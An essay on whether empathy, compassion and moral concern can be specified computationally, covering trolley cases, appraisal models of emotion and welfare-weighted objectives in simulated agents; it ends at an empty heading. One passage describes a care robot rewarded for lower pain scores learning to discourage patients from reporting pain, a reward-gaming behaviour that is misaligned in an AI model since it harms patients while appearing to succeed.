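# Can empathy, compassion and moral concern be specified in a computational model, and what do trolley problems show about machine moral judgement?

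## What would have to be specified, and the trolley cases

Researchers in artificial empathy try to build systems that recognise what someone feels and respond well to it, while those in the neighbouring field of machine ethics try to build systems whose decisions stay within moral limits. Both groups have to turn words such as "empathy", "concern" and "wrong" into something a computer can run. The usual test of machine ethics has been the trolley problem, a set of imagined emergencies in which one death would prevent five. The words need to be defined before the test is examined, because everyday speech doesn't distinguish between several of the capacities they describe.

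### An injured man and a passer-by

Suppose a walker finds a man with a broken leg on a hill path. From his face and breathing, she works out that he is in severe pain and afraid she will leave. This is cognitive empathy, which means working out what someone else is thinking or feeling, without necessarily caring about it. Her own stomach tightens and she becomes frightened too. This is affective empathy, a change in one's own state to match someone else's. If his suffering moves her to relieve it, she has compassion, whether or not she shares his feelings. Moral concern is wider. It means treating another's interests as reasons for action in their own right, including interests that have nothing to do with pain. For example, she has a reason not to go through his wallet while his eyes are shut, even if he would never find out. Moral judgement is deciding whether an act is wrong, permissible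 or required. The walker makes a moral judgement when she decides whether she may break into a locked hut to get him blankets.

Any of these can occur without the others. A torturer reads pain expertly and uses that skill to cause more of it. Babies cry when they hear other babies cry, which *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* gives as an example of feeling what others feel without necessarily keeping track of whose feeling it is. An adult can share someone's distress and not help. *Empathy and psychopathology in children and adolescents* describes "personal distress" as a self-focused reaction that brings a wish to reduce one's own discomfort, and a walker in that state might hurry on down the hill. A nurse at the end of a long shift may splint the leg gently and well without feeling any of the pain. A trustee who guards a contented stranger's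 savings shows moral concern without compassion, because the stranger isn't suffering.

Stietz, Jauk and colleagues (2019), in *Dissociating Empathy From Perspective-Taking*, review behavioural and neural evidence that reading a feeling is distinct from sharing it. A gap between reading and caring also appears in simulation. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, built agents that play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Each agent has an other-regarding weight, a number that sets how much its partner's outcomes count in its planning. With that weight at zero, agents that learned to predict their partners cooperated hardly more than agents that did not learn. Lasting cooperation needed a large enough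 weight. This is one game with a very simple kind of agent, but it shows that giving an agent the ability to predict others does not also give it concern for them.

It is harder to say whether moral judgement survives the loss of concern. One way to find out is to study people with psychopathic traits, which include callousness and a lack of empathy and remorse. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a meta-analysis by Marshall and colleagues that found only a small relationship between such traits and unusual moral judgements. A 2013 study, *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, found that these traits affect what people choose to do but not what they judge to be right. This evidence suggests that people can recognise what is right without caring much about it. But a 2015 study, *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical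 Harm*, did find a difference in judgement when it asked separately about causing emotional distress. It proposes that standard moral dilemmas test abstract principles, so people can answer them by reasoning about words, without the feelings normally involved. If that is right, trolley-style dilemmas are a poor way to detect missing concern in humans as well as machines.

Not all psychologists use the terms this way. *What is Sympathy?* notes that some researchers prefer a broad notion of empathy that covers sharing, contagion, perspective-taking and distress together. *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* adopts a narrower definition by de Vignemont and Singer, which has four conditions: one experiences an affective state; it resembles another person's; observing or imagining that person's feeling brought it on; and one knows that the other person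 is its source. Because the first condition requires experience, this definition rules out empathy in a system that feels nothing, regardless of what the system does.

### Ways of specifying, and what would count as success

Specification means defining what a system should do or value. A designer who wanted a care robot to treat the man on the path well could write rules, such as "if a person reports pain, fetch help" and "never give a drug without a prescription." Rules are easy to inspect, but they don't cover situations their author did not foresee. The designer could instead choose a reward, such as a point for every drop in the patient's pain score, and let the robot discover what earns points. This handles unforeseen situations better, but the robot will learn whatever lowers the score, and discouraging the patient from reporting pain would lower it. The designer could also train the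 robot to imitate good nurses, using thousands of records of their work. The robot would then learn what the nurses did, including their mistakes, but not necessarily why they did it.

Most current systems learn from rewards, examples, or both. A reinforcement-learning agent starts by acting more or less at random and receives numerical rewards. It adjusts its internal settings to make the actions that led to larger total rewards over time more likely. Its builders shape its behaviour indirectly, by choosing how to compute the reward.

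A language model first learns from examples. Its developers train a neural network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of mostly human writing, adjusting its settings slightly after each error. They then train it on sample conversations and reward answers that people or other models rate highly, often against a written list of principles. The finished chatbot therefore draws on all three methods.

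A specification must also define success. The least demanding standard is right behaviour: the robot fetches help, speaks kindly and leaves the wallet alone. A stricter standard is the right functional state, an internal state defined by its causes and effects, whether or not it is felt. For compassion, signs of suffering would trigger this state, which would drive the robot to help in unfamiliar situations as well as rehearsed ones. The strictest standard is felt experience. Moral judgement divides in a similar way, since a system can copy the right verdict without any internal state that responds to the reasons for it.

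Most disputes in the subject depend on which of these standards the speaker has in mind. One person calls a chatbot's condolences to a widow compassionate, and another replies that nothing in the machine is sorry. They may still agree about every fact they can check. The claims also require different evidence. Transcripts are evidence about behaviour, and experiments on a system's internal workings are evidence about functional states. Philosophers disagree about whether anything could settle the question of experience.

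### The trolley cases

The trolley problem entered philosophy as a side illustration in an argument about abortion. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose which of two narrow tracks to take. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track the driver chooses. Foot compared the driver with a judge facing rioters who hold five hostages and demand a culprit for a crime. The judge does not know who committed it and can save the hostages only by framing and executing an innocent man. Although both choices set one life against five, Foot assumed we would say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, while framing the innocent man would appal most of us.

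The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the trolley problem and supplied most of the cases people now remember. In *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976), she compared the driver with a surgeon who could cut up one healthy person to provide organs for five dying patients. The footbridge case comes from the same paper. A course handout, *Thomson, Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (2022), paraphrases it: a man called George stands on a footbridge, sees an out-of-control trolley heading for five people, and can save them by pushing a heavy man into its path.

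The switch and loop cases in their familiar form come from Thomson (1985), *The Trolley Problem*. In the switch case, the trolley's brakes have failed and its driver has fainted, but a passer-by can throw a switch to send it on to a side track, where it will kill one workman instead of five. In the loop case, the side track circles back to join the main one. The five are thin, but their bodies together would stop the trolley before it reached the one, who is heavy enough to stop it alone before it reached the five. If the side track were empty, turning the trolley would still save the five in the switch case, but in the loop case the trolley would come round and kill them.

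Thomson reported that everybody she asked, informally rather than in a survey, thought the driver may turn the trolley but that it was wrong to push the man off the bridge. The puzzle is why only the first is permissible when both would sacrifice one person to save the same number. Lillehammer, in *The Trolley Problem*, a later collection of essays under the same title, stresses that the problem lies in the comparison between two cases and not in any single tragic choice. A system that outputs "divert" in the switch case has given what psychologists call the utilitarian answer, which sacrifices one to save more, but someone who rejects utilitarianism can give it too. Only the pattern of answers across several cases begins to show what the system is responding to.

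### Double effect and its rivals

The oldest candidate explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which Foot discussed because Catholic writers had used it to decide when an operation that kills a fetus is permissible. It holds that causing a foreseen harm may be permissible even when intending the same harm as a means is not. Textbook versions usually set four conditions: the act must be permissible apart from the harm; the agent must not aim at the harm as an end; the harm must not be the means to the good result; and the good must be weighty enough to justify the harm. Foot illustrated the last condition with merchants who knowingly sell poisonous cooking oil. They are murderers even though they do not aim at anyone's death, because earning a living does not justify the killing.

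The tram driver passes the test because he does not need the man on the side track to die. If the man clings to a foothold and survives as the tram goes by, the driver does not then kill him. The judge does need a death, so if his victim proves hard to hang, he must kill him in some other way. The footbridge case resembles the judge's because the plan fails if the heavy man misses the track.

The doctrine of double effect requires a way to decide which harms are intended. Someone might say that he wanted only to stop the trolley with the man's body and regretted the man's death. Foot ridiculed this argument with an example in which cavers dynamite a fat man stuck in the mouth of a cave and say they meant only to blow him into small pieces. Yet she admitted that it is hard to state how closely a harm must be connected to the plan to count as part of it, and any formal version of the doctrine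 has the same problem.

Foot gave up the doctrine in favour of a distinction between negative duties, not to injure people, and positive duties, to bring them aid. The driver will kill either five people or one, so he faces only negative duties and should do the least injury. The judge would have to injure one person to aid others, and the duty not to injure is generally stricter. Her main evidence was a case in which a hospital could save five patients by making a gas whose fumes would kill a sixth patient who cannot be moved. Making the gas still seems wrong, even though the sixth patient's death would be purely a side effect.

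Thomson's switch case in turn raises a problem for Foot. Unlike the driver, the bystander kills nobody if he does nothing, but he lets five people die. If he throws the switch, he kills one. A rule that killing one is always worse than letting five die would therefore forbid him to throw it. The table compares Thomson's 1985 verdicts with the two principles.

| Case | Thomson in 1985 | "Killing one is worse than letting five die" | Double effect |
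|---|---|---|---|
| Tram driver | May turn | May turn (he kills either way) | May turn |
| Switch | May turn | May not | May turn |
| Loop | May turn | May not | May not, if hitting the one counts as the means |
| Footbridge | May not push | May not | May not |
| Surgeon | May not operate | May not | May not |
| Hospital gas | May not make it | May not | May make it |

The loop case in the table is the strongest evidence against the idea that the wrong lies in using a person. Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference, though she granted that some people feel more discomfort about that case. She proposed instead that the bystander may turn the trolley because he makes something that already threatens five threaten one instead, and does so by means that do not in themselves infringe anyone's rights. Turning a trolley towards a workman does him no wrong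 if it somehow misses him, whereas shoving a man off a bridge wrongs him even if he lands unhurt. This account fits every case in the table, but Thomson chose it partly for that reason, and she conceded that she did "not find it clear why there should be" an exemption for redirected threats.

In 2008 Thomson changed her mind about the bystander. *Thomson's Trolley Switch* (Shaver, 2011) sets out her argument. If the bystander could also turn the trolley onto himself, morality would not require him to do so, but if he declined, he could not decently impose on the workman a sacrifice he would not make himself. The same holds for a bystander who does not have that option but would have declined it. One who would have accepted it still lacks the workman's consent, and has a permissible alternative in doing nothing. On this view the bystander may not divert the trolley, although the driver still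 must. Killing is worse than letting die, and the trolley problem is, in the words of a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, a "nonproblem".

Shaver raises a good objection. Someone who would not accept a blackened toenail to save five strangers has a poor character, but he should still blacken someone else's toenail if that is necessary to save them. What he would be willing to suffer reflects his character but does not determine what he may do. People also knew all along that the workman had not consented to die, and most of them still thought that the bystander may divert the trolley.

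Philosophers still disagree about the switch case. In Lillehammer's collection, FitzPatrick argues that Thomson should have kept her earlier view that the bystander may divert the trolley. Kamm agrees that he may, and Graham defends the bystander's freedom not to divert it against Frowe's argument that he must. Anyone who marks a machine right or wrong on this case is therefore using an answer that most people accept but that Thomson, who devised the case, came to reject.

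## Computing an emotion from an appraisal of events

A machine that responds emotionally needs a procedure for getting from an event to an emotion. Many hand-built systems take this procedure from appraisal theory. The theory's basic claim, as Ellsworth and Scherer present it in *Appraisal Processes in Emotion* (2003), is that people's emotions usually arise from how they perceive their circumstances. To appraise an event is to evaluate it against an agent's goals and beliefs. The same exam mark delights one student and disappoints another because they hoped for different results.

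Suppose a program learns that its user's train may be cancelled. It checks whether this blocks any goal, how much the goal matters, how likely the cancellation is, who caused it and whether anyone can still do something about it. A stored table links each pattern of answers to an emotion. A blocked goal gives fear while the cancellation is only possible, and sadness once it is certain. If someone else is to blame and the user can still act, the table gives anger. The emotion's intensity depends on the importance of the goal and the likelihood of the outcome.

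### Pity in the OCC scheme

The OCC scheme, named after Ortony, Clore and Collins, sorts emotions into reactions to events, to what agents do, and to objects. They introduced it in 1988 and refined it in the second edition of their book, *The cognitive structure of emotions* (2022). The scheme is precise enough to turn into code or logic. *A logical formalization of the OCC theory of emotions* (Adam, Herzig and Longin, 2009) defines all but two of its 22 emotions in logic.

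*Emotion Categories* (Elliott, 2021) lists four main reactions to the fortunes of other people. When an event is desirable for another person, someone pleased about it is happy for them, and someone displeased about it feels resentment. When the event is undesirable for the other person, someone pleased about it gloats, and someone displeased about it feels sorry for them, or pities them. All four reactions depend on a presumption about how the other person sees the event, given that person's goals. If a program's model of a colleague wrongly includes the goal of getting a promotion, the program will compute pity for him when he misses it.

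The program must also determine whether the agent is pleased or displeased. In a scheme from DFKI, a German AI research centre, this depends on how much the agent likes the person affected, scored from −1 to 1. A bad event for someone the agent likes produces pity, and the same event for someone it dislikes produces gloating. The program then adjusts the emotion's strength according to how much the person deserves the event. In Elliott's account, pity for a friend is weaker if the friend seems to deserve the misfortune and stronger if not, while gloating over an adversary is stronger if the adversary seems to deserve it.

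In the case of the injured man on the hill path, the broken leg might be 0.8 bad for him and the agent's liking for him might be 0.5. All the numbers in this example are invented, and so is the rule for combining them, because a programmer has to choose one. The potential for pity is the product of these two numbers, multiplied by 1.5 if he did not deserve the fall or by 0.5 if he did. An emotion occurs only to the extent that its potential exceeds a threshold, here 0.2. For an innocent man the potential is 0.8 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.6, which leaves pity of 0.4. If he had climbed over a barrier marked "danger", the potential would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the agent would feel no pity. If he had climbed the barrier and the agent's liking for him were −0.5, the agent would gloat instead. Deservingness strengthens gloating, so the potential would be 0.6 again, which leaves gloating of 0.4.

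### Appraisals that change from moment to moment

Feelings can change several times in a few seconds, but the 1988 scheme focused more on classifying emotions than on how one gives way to another. In *EMA*, Marsella and Gratch (2009) describe a program designed to model these changes. EMA, short for "emotion and adaptation", represents past events, the present state of the world and possible futures from the agent's point of view. It assigns probabilities to uncertain outcomes. Outcomes the agent cares about also have utilities, which are numbers for how much the agent wants or dislikes them. The program appraises every item in this representation, and does so again whenever the representation changes. Marsella and Gratch argue that appraisal is always quick and that slow emotions come from slow thinking about the situation, whereas some psychologists explain quick and slow emotions by separate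 quick and slow kinds of appraisal.

The strongest recent appraisal, adjusted for the agent's overall mood, triggers a response called coping. An agent with some control over the problem tends to act, make a plan or ask for help. An agent with little control tends to change its own beliefs or desires instead. It may lower its estimate of the danger, which Marsella and Gratch call wishful thinking, or care less about the threatened goal, which they call distancing. Either kind of coping changes what the agent is appraising and so leads to new appraisals.

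Their main example is a 2.6-second video of an actor reacting to a pigeon that flew in through the window during filming for a study of gesture. The actor, who is holding an umbrella, appears startled, backs away and raises the umbrella as if to hit the bird, then covers her mouth and moves forward to help it. The table shows how EMA reconstructs the episode.

| Change in the agent's picture | Emotion | Coping |
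|---|---|---|
| An unexpected sound | Surprise | Turn towards it |
| A bird is approaching, may attack, and is too close to hit | Fear | Run away |
| The bird is now far enough away to hit | Anger | Plan a strike and raise the umbrella |
| The bird is tangled in another actor's hair and hurt, and no longer a threat | Anger | Help the bird |

Marsella and Gratch acknowledge that the last emotion looks wrong. The video suggests something closer to empathy, but EMA labelled the reaction as anger because only its rule for guilt included harm to others. The simulated actor still helps the bird, because Marsella and Gratch had specified that she prefers it unharmed and knows an action that would help it.

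They also supplied by hand the inference that the bird might attack and the number of milliseconds each action takes. They say these free parameters give them considerable latitude in fitting the model to the video, so the pigeon example illustrates the model but doesn't test it. Better evidence comes from their earlier studies, in which EMA's appraisals and coping agreed well with people's responses to artificial situations.

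### Working out what someone else feels

Pity in OCC depends on a presumption about what another person wants, but the scheme does not explain how to form that presumption. In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) built a model that infers what a person wants from a single choice. They used the British television game *Golden Balls*, in which two players talk in front of an audience and then secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, each gets half; if only one steals, that player gets everything; and if both steal, neither gets anything.

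The model starts with a theory of how players choose. Simulated players differ in how much they care about money, about not getting more than the other player and about not getting less. They also differ in how likely they think the opponent is to split. Without an audience, the expected utility of a choice is an average over what the opponent might do:

expected utility = Σ P(opponent's choice) × [*w*₁·*v*(money − winnings expected beforehand) − *w*₂·*v*(amount more than opponent) − *w*₃·*v*(amount less than opponent)]

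The weights *w* represent what the player cares about. The function *v* works like a logarithm, so an extra thousand dollars matters less in a large pot than in a small one. For the public game, the model adds three weights for how much the player wants others to think well of their values. The player is more likely to make a choice with higher expected utility, but sometimes chooses the worse option.

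Houlihan and colleagues then run this theory backwards with Bayes's rule, a method known as inverse planning:

P(values and beliefs | choice) ∝ P(choice | values and beliefs) × P(values and beliefs)

The model assigns a higher probability to a set of values if those values would have made the observed choice likely. When a player called Arthur splits, for example, the model raises the probability that he dislikes taking more than his share and that he expected his opponent, Bella, to split too.

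Once Bella's choice is revealed, the model computes Arthur's appraisals by comparing the result with what he wanted, what he expected, and what would have happened if either player had chosen differently. If Bella stole, Arthur is worse off than she is, which he did not expect and which would not have happened if she had kept her promise. To connect such appraisals with emotions, Houlihan and colleagues asked 554 people to predict how strongly players would feel each of 20 emotions, and fitted the model to their answers. In the fitted model, envy, for example, depends on ending up further behind the other player than expected.

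The researchers compared the model's predictions with those of another 1,512 people for 20 made-up players, each with a photograph and a brief description such as "software engineer at Google". On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the model scored 0.854. A version that did not learn about a player's values from the player's choice scored 0.762. A version in which players cared only about money scored 0.663 and largely failed to predict envy, guilt, gratitude and respect. It also failed to match people's expectation that a player who split the pot would be about as joyful as one who stole twice as much.

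A harder test was to predict how people's answers would shift when a particular person replaced the generic player in the same situation. The full model scored 0.439, and the two reduced versions scored 0.089 and 0.116. The human observers often disagreed with each other about these shifts.

All these scores measure agreement with onlookers. Houlihan and colleagues did not compare the predictions with what players really felt, because they wanted to model people's intuitive theory of emotion, whether or not it is accurate. The model therefore imitates the cognitive empathy of ordinary people, including their mistakes. The game is also unusually easy to describe, since two choices and a sum of money capture the whole event. For a family quarrel, someone would have to decide which features matter before the calculation could begin.

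### Robots that mirror and appraise

An agent that meets people face to face also has to react before it has worked out what is going on. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) reviews how designers of robots and virtual characters have handled this. One approach borrows from the perception-action model, a psychological theory in which perceiving someone's state calls up a similar state in the observer. Yalçin and DiPaola used it in 2020 to link affective and cognitive processes in one architecture. The agent perceives a person through channels such as face and voice, a controller chooses a response, and the agent expresses it. At the low level, the controller mirrors the person's emotion, for example by answering a frown with a frown. At the high level, it takes the person's perspective, and a designer can have it use appraisal to work out why the person is upset. Lim and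 Yalçin stress that the levels differ in the processing between perception and expression, so a sad face alone does not show which kind of empathy produced it.

Mirroring can be quite convincing. People perceived affective empathy in the conversational agent M-Path from its facial expressions alone, and adding words made no significant difference. Context also matters. People found it odd that MAX, a game-playing character, cheered when its human opponent won a competitive game, but a version of MAX without emotions irritated them more.

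These studies measured how people perceived the agents. Affective empathy also needs a change in the agent's own state, and copying a frown with a motor may change nothing else in the machine. Lim and Okuno's robot goes further because it has physical states of its own to connect with what it sees. Lim had proposed treating a low battery or an overheated motor as a kind of distress. The robot has an artificial counterpart of the insula, a brain region that some neuroscientists think links bodily states to emotions, and it learned from caregivers who praised, scolded and comforted it. This begins to give the robot a functional state that could match someone else's. Lim and Yalçin think a fixed table of bad states and matching behaviours is not enough for real feeling.

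Appraisal in robots has had mixed results. *Towards more humane machines* (Paiva, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments with EMYS, a robot head that computes OCC emotions as it plays games. In one experiment, it told its opponent after each round how it felt, for instance that wanting to win had made it frightened. People felt no closer to it than to a version that only made small talk. They usually lost to the robot, so the researchers repeated the study with a robot that played less well, and sharing emotions still did not change how people saw it.

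Paiva and colleagues had a robot play a Portuguese card game in pairs and treat its partner's cards as if it had played them itself. A bad card from the partner then produced shame instead of the reproach it would normally produce. The researchers had not yet tested whether this made people better teammates.

### Computing pity without helping

In the card game, the designer decides in advance what the agent's goals are, whom it likes and whose actions it takes responsibility for. The calculation then follows from those choices. A robot that uses liking to compute pity therefore has favouritism built in, although Paiva and colleagues hope that artificial empathy can avoid the human habit of favouring people who are nearby or in one's own group. The designer could set liking to the same value for everyone, but appraisal theory provides no reason to do so.

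The right emotion also does not guarantee the right behaviour. In the hill-path example, pity of 0.4 is only a number, which a programmer could use to trigger a call for help, a sympathetic sentence or nothing.

Marsella and Gratch call EMA's emotion labels mainly a convenience, because the underlying appraisals determine what the agent does. Their simulated actor helped the pigeon while labelled angry, because the bird's injury had negative utility for her. If that utility were zero, the model would still represent the injury, but she would have no reason of her own to help.

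Even a negative utility for the bird's injury may not be enough to keep the actor concerned about it. If she could do nothing for the bird, EMA's preference for distancing in uncontrollable situations could lead her to care less. People do sometimes protect themselves this way, so this may be realistic in a model of human emotion. It would be dangerous in a care robot, because the robot would stop caring about the patients whose pain is hardest to relieve. A designer who wants dependable help has to make the patient's welfare one of the robot's own lasting goals, and prevent the robot from coping by lowering its importance.

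## Giving another's welfare weight in an agent's objective

The most direct way to make a patient's welfare one of a robot's goals is to add it to the robot's objective, multiplied by a weight that sets how much it counts. Researchers have tried this in small simulated worlds, where they can switch the weight on and off without changing the agent's information.

### Coupling one agent's needs to another's

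In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) modelled their agents on homeostasis, the process by which living bodies keep their internal conditions within safe limits. Each agent has an energy level and a "drive", a number that grows as its energy moves away from the ideal. The agent's reward at each step is proportional to the fall in its drive, so eating earns a reward when the agent is hungry but not when it is full.

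Their simplest task imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh when only one of them could reach it. One agent, the Possessor, controls the food, and the other, the Partner, can do nothing. Each has either High or Low energy. At each step, an agent with High energy has a 0.1 chance of dropping to Low, where it stays until it gets food. The Possessor also chooses at each step either to eat, which sets its own energy to High, or to pass the food, which sets the Partner's energy to High. The episode ends if either agent stays at Low for ten steps in a row.

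Yoshida and Man trained the Possessor under four conditions. In two of them they coupled the agents by adding the Partner's drive to the Possessor's own:

D = D_self + *w* · D_partner, with *w* = 0.5

| Condition | Possessor observes Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Hardly ever passes food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Much the same as "none" |
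| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passes food often, needed or not |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passes food mostly when the Partner is Low |

The weight matters because passing food helps the Partner but puts the Possessor at risk of hunger. The drive is −ln P, where P scores how desirable a state is. P is 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low, so the drive is about 0.05 at High and 3.00 at Low. Suppose the Possessor is well fed and the Partner is hungry. If the Possessor eats, it is certain to stay at High, and the Partner stays at Low. If it passes the food, the Partner recovers, but the Possessor has a 0.1 chance of becoming hungry, so its own expected drive is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00, or about 0.35.

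| Action | Possessor's expected drive | Partner's drive | Total at *w* = 0 | Total at *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| Pass | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The agent chooses the action with the lowest total, so it eats at *w* = 0 and passes at *w* = 0.5. Passing gives the agent a 0.1 chance of going hungry but is certain to end the Partner's hunger, so it lowers the total at any weight above 0.1. When both are hungry, by the same calculation, the Possessor feeds itself first unless *w* is greater than 1. The trained agents also took later steps into account, which this calculation leaves out.

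A selfish Possessor that always eats loses no reward if the Partner starves, even though that ends the episode for both of them. The Possessor stays at High, so its drive never falls and its reward is zero at every step.

The same pattern held in two harder tasks. In one, the Possessor had to carry food from one end of a row of five positions to a Partner trapped at the other end. In the other, both agents moved freely around a field, and an agent whose energy fell too low could not move until the other fed it. Coupled agents learned to fetch food for an immobile partner, but agents that only observed their partner's energy never learned to help.

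These agents had direct access to their partner's energy, which no real robot has. Yoshida and Man therefore gave each agent a kind of face, made up of five numbers that a fixed network, the same for both agents, computed from its energy. The Possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then applied what it had learned to the Partner's expression. In the row of five positions, pairs survived for about 350 steps when the Possessor only inferred the Partner's state, about 2,100 when the inferred state counted in its drive, and 2,600 to 2,800 when the Possessor could also use the expression to decide what to do. An untrained decoder with random settings still brought survival to between 1,100 and 1,600 steps, with wide variation between runs. This did not happen in the simpler food-sharing task, and Yoshida and Man do not yet have a firm explanation.

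Yoshida and Man point out in their analysis of the task that passing food can only reduce the Possessor's own reward. An agent that maximises its own reward therefore has no reason to learn to pass food at *w* = 0, so this half of the main result was certain in advance. The more informative half is that one added term was enough to produce long sequences of helpful actions that nobody had programmed.

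They call the coupling affective empathy, which is slightly stronger than the equation supports. The Partner's hunger raises the Possessor's drive but doesn't change the Possessor's energy. The same equation would describe an agent that didn't share the hunger and only treated it as a penalty, so *w* is an other-regarding weight whether or not the agent feels anything.

### How much weight is enough

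The Partner in the food-sharing task cannot help or harm anyone. Albarracin and colleagues studied a case where both agents can do either, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The agents choose between actions by comparing

G_social = (1 − λ) · G_self + λ · G_other

where G_self and G_other are the two players' expected payoffs with the sign reversed, so lower is better. The other-regarding weight λ runs from 0, for an agent that considers only itself, to 1, for an agent that considers only its partner.

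The payoffs determine how much weight an agent must give its partner's welfare to cooperate in a single round. Let *q* be the chance that the partner cooperates.

| Agent's action | Agent's expected payoff | Partner's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3*q* | 3*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 2*q* |
| Defect | 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* | 1 − *q* |

Cooperating costs the agent 1 + *q* and gives the partner 4 − *q*. It is worth doing when λ(4 − *q*) is at least (1 − λ)(1 + *q*), which simplifies to

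λ ≥ (1 + *q*) / 5

An agent cooperates with a partner who is certain to defect (*q* = 0) if λ is above 0.2, but with one who is certain to cooperate only if λ is above 0.4. An agent with λ = 0.3 therefore cooperates with the defector and defects against the cooperator, the reverse of what most people would call fair. It does so because cooperating with a defector loses it only 1 point and gives the defector 4, while cooperating with a cooperator loses it 2 and gives the cooperator 3. The weight makes the agent sensitive to how much good it can do and how much it must give up, but not to what its partner deserves.

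The boundary in the simulations is a different quantity from the one in the one-round formula, because the simulated agents play 100 rounds, choose with some randomness and form expectations from past play. When both agents had the same λ and learned about each other, they both cooperated in 20% of rounds at λ = 0.3, 53% at 0.4, 83% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.7. The λ at which they both cooperated in half the rounds, about 0.4, is close to the boundary the one-round formula gives for an agent that expects cooperation.

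An agent's expectations can move this boundary a long way. Albarracin and colleagues report two experiments in which an agent with λ = 0.2 and a fixed way of predicting others meets a partner with λ = 0.7. The pair cooperated in 49% of rounds in one experiment and 1.8% in the other. With the amount of randomness used in several of the paper's simulations, the one-round formula gives a 50% chance of cooperating for an agent that expects defection and 1.8% for one that expects cooperation. The agent therefore probably made different predictions in the two experiments, although it had the same weight in both.

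Better prediction did not replace the weight on a partner's welfare, λ. Learning agents with λ = 0 still failed to cooperate, while in pairs with λ = 0.6 both agents cooperated in 95% of rounds. Learning helped most near the boundary, where it added about six percentage points. The researchers also tried a negative weight, which makes an agent value its partner's losses. Both agents defected in 100% of rounds in spiteful pairs and 99.9% in indifferent pairs, so an observer of this game could not tell malice from indifference.

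An agent that plans ahead can cooperate with less concern for its partner if the partner reciprocates. An agent with λ = 0.3 played against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move. It cooperated in 47% of rounds when it considered only the current round and in 95% when it looked one round further, because cooperating now would bring cooperation next time. A far-sighted agent can therefore look more caring than it is when its partner can return a favour. Its lack of concern would show with a partner who never can, like the Partner in the food-sharing task.

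### Objectives built on gaps, options and likeness

A welfare term is not the only thing a designer can add. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt had proposed to explain why people in laboratory games often turn down unequal gains. Player *i*, one of *N* players, receives

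U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

where *r* is what each player earned and the sums run over all the other players. The α term penalises falling behind others and the β term penalises getting ahead of them. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these envy and guilt. Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05, which makes envy far stronger. If one of five players has 10 apples and the rest have 2, guilt costs the rich player 0.4. If one has 2 and the rest have 10, envy costs the poor player 40.

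Groups of five learning agents played two video games about collecting apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from a river, which earns nothing. Ordinary agents failed to sustain the orchard. When all five agents had the guilt term, two of them regularly cleaned the river and the group's total earnings were high. Envy did not help. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, and a patch that is stripped bare never recovers. Guilt helped only slightly in this game, but a single envious agent could protect the orchard by fining players who took too much. Any player could give up 1 point to fine another player 50, and the fines used up a large share of what the group gained.

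When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. Learning agents find it hard to connect picking an apple now with an empty orchard hundreds of steps later, and an immediate penalty removes the need to make that connection. The agents cooperated because the penalty warned them early, and they did not have to understand what would happen to the others.

Inequity aversion also differs from concern in that it can reward another player's loss. With five players and α = 5, an envious agent gains 1.25 points for every point that a richer player loses. In a separate two-player game, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed the other player's apples even though they got none of them, while guilty agents gave away apples from their own supply. Only the guilt term, which has the smaller coefficient, resembles moral concern.

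Franzmeyer (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trains a helper to maximise the number of states another agent can reach in the future, so the helper does not need to know what that agent wants. Opening a door for someone, for example, helps them wherever they are going. Franzmeyer found that such helpers performed about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better.

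A count of reachable states gives every state equal weight, so unlocking ten empty rooms counts for more than fetching one painkiller. The method would still help the injured man on the hill path, because carrying him to a road would greatly increase his options. It would do little for a dying patient who wants company and relief from pain but has few options whatever anyone does.

*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) proposes changing how a network represents other people instead of adding a welfare term. It describes a way to fine-tune language models so that they process "self" and "other" more alike. The researchers run the model on a prompt about itself and on a matching prompt about someone else, measure the distance between the two sets of internal activations, and adjust the model to reduce it. They applied this to three models, repeating it five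 times with different random seeds, and tested them on a text scenario about deception.

That test measures honesty, so it does not show whether such a model would help anyone. The training target also fails to distinguish a model that represents others as favourably as itself from one that is indifferent to both, because the distance is zero in either case. Complete overlap would be a problem too, since a helper has to know whose leg is broken. De Vignemont and Singer rightly included that knowledge in their definition of empathy.

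### Lowering the number without helping

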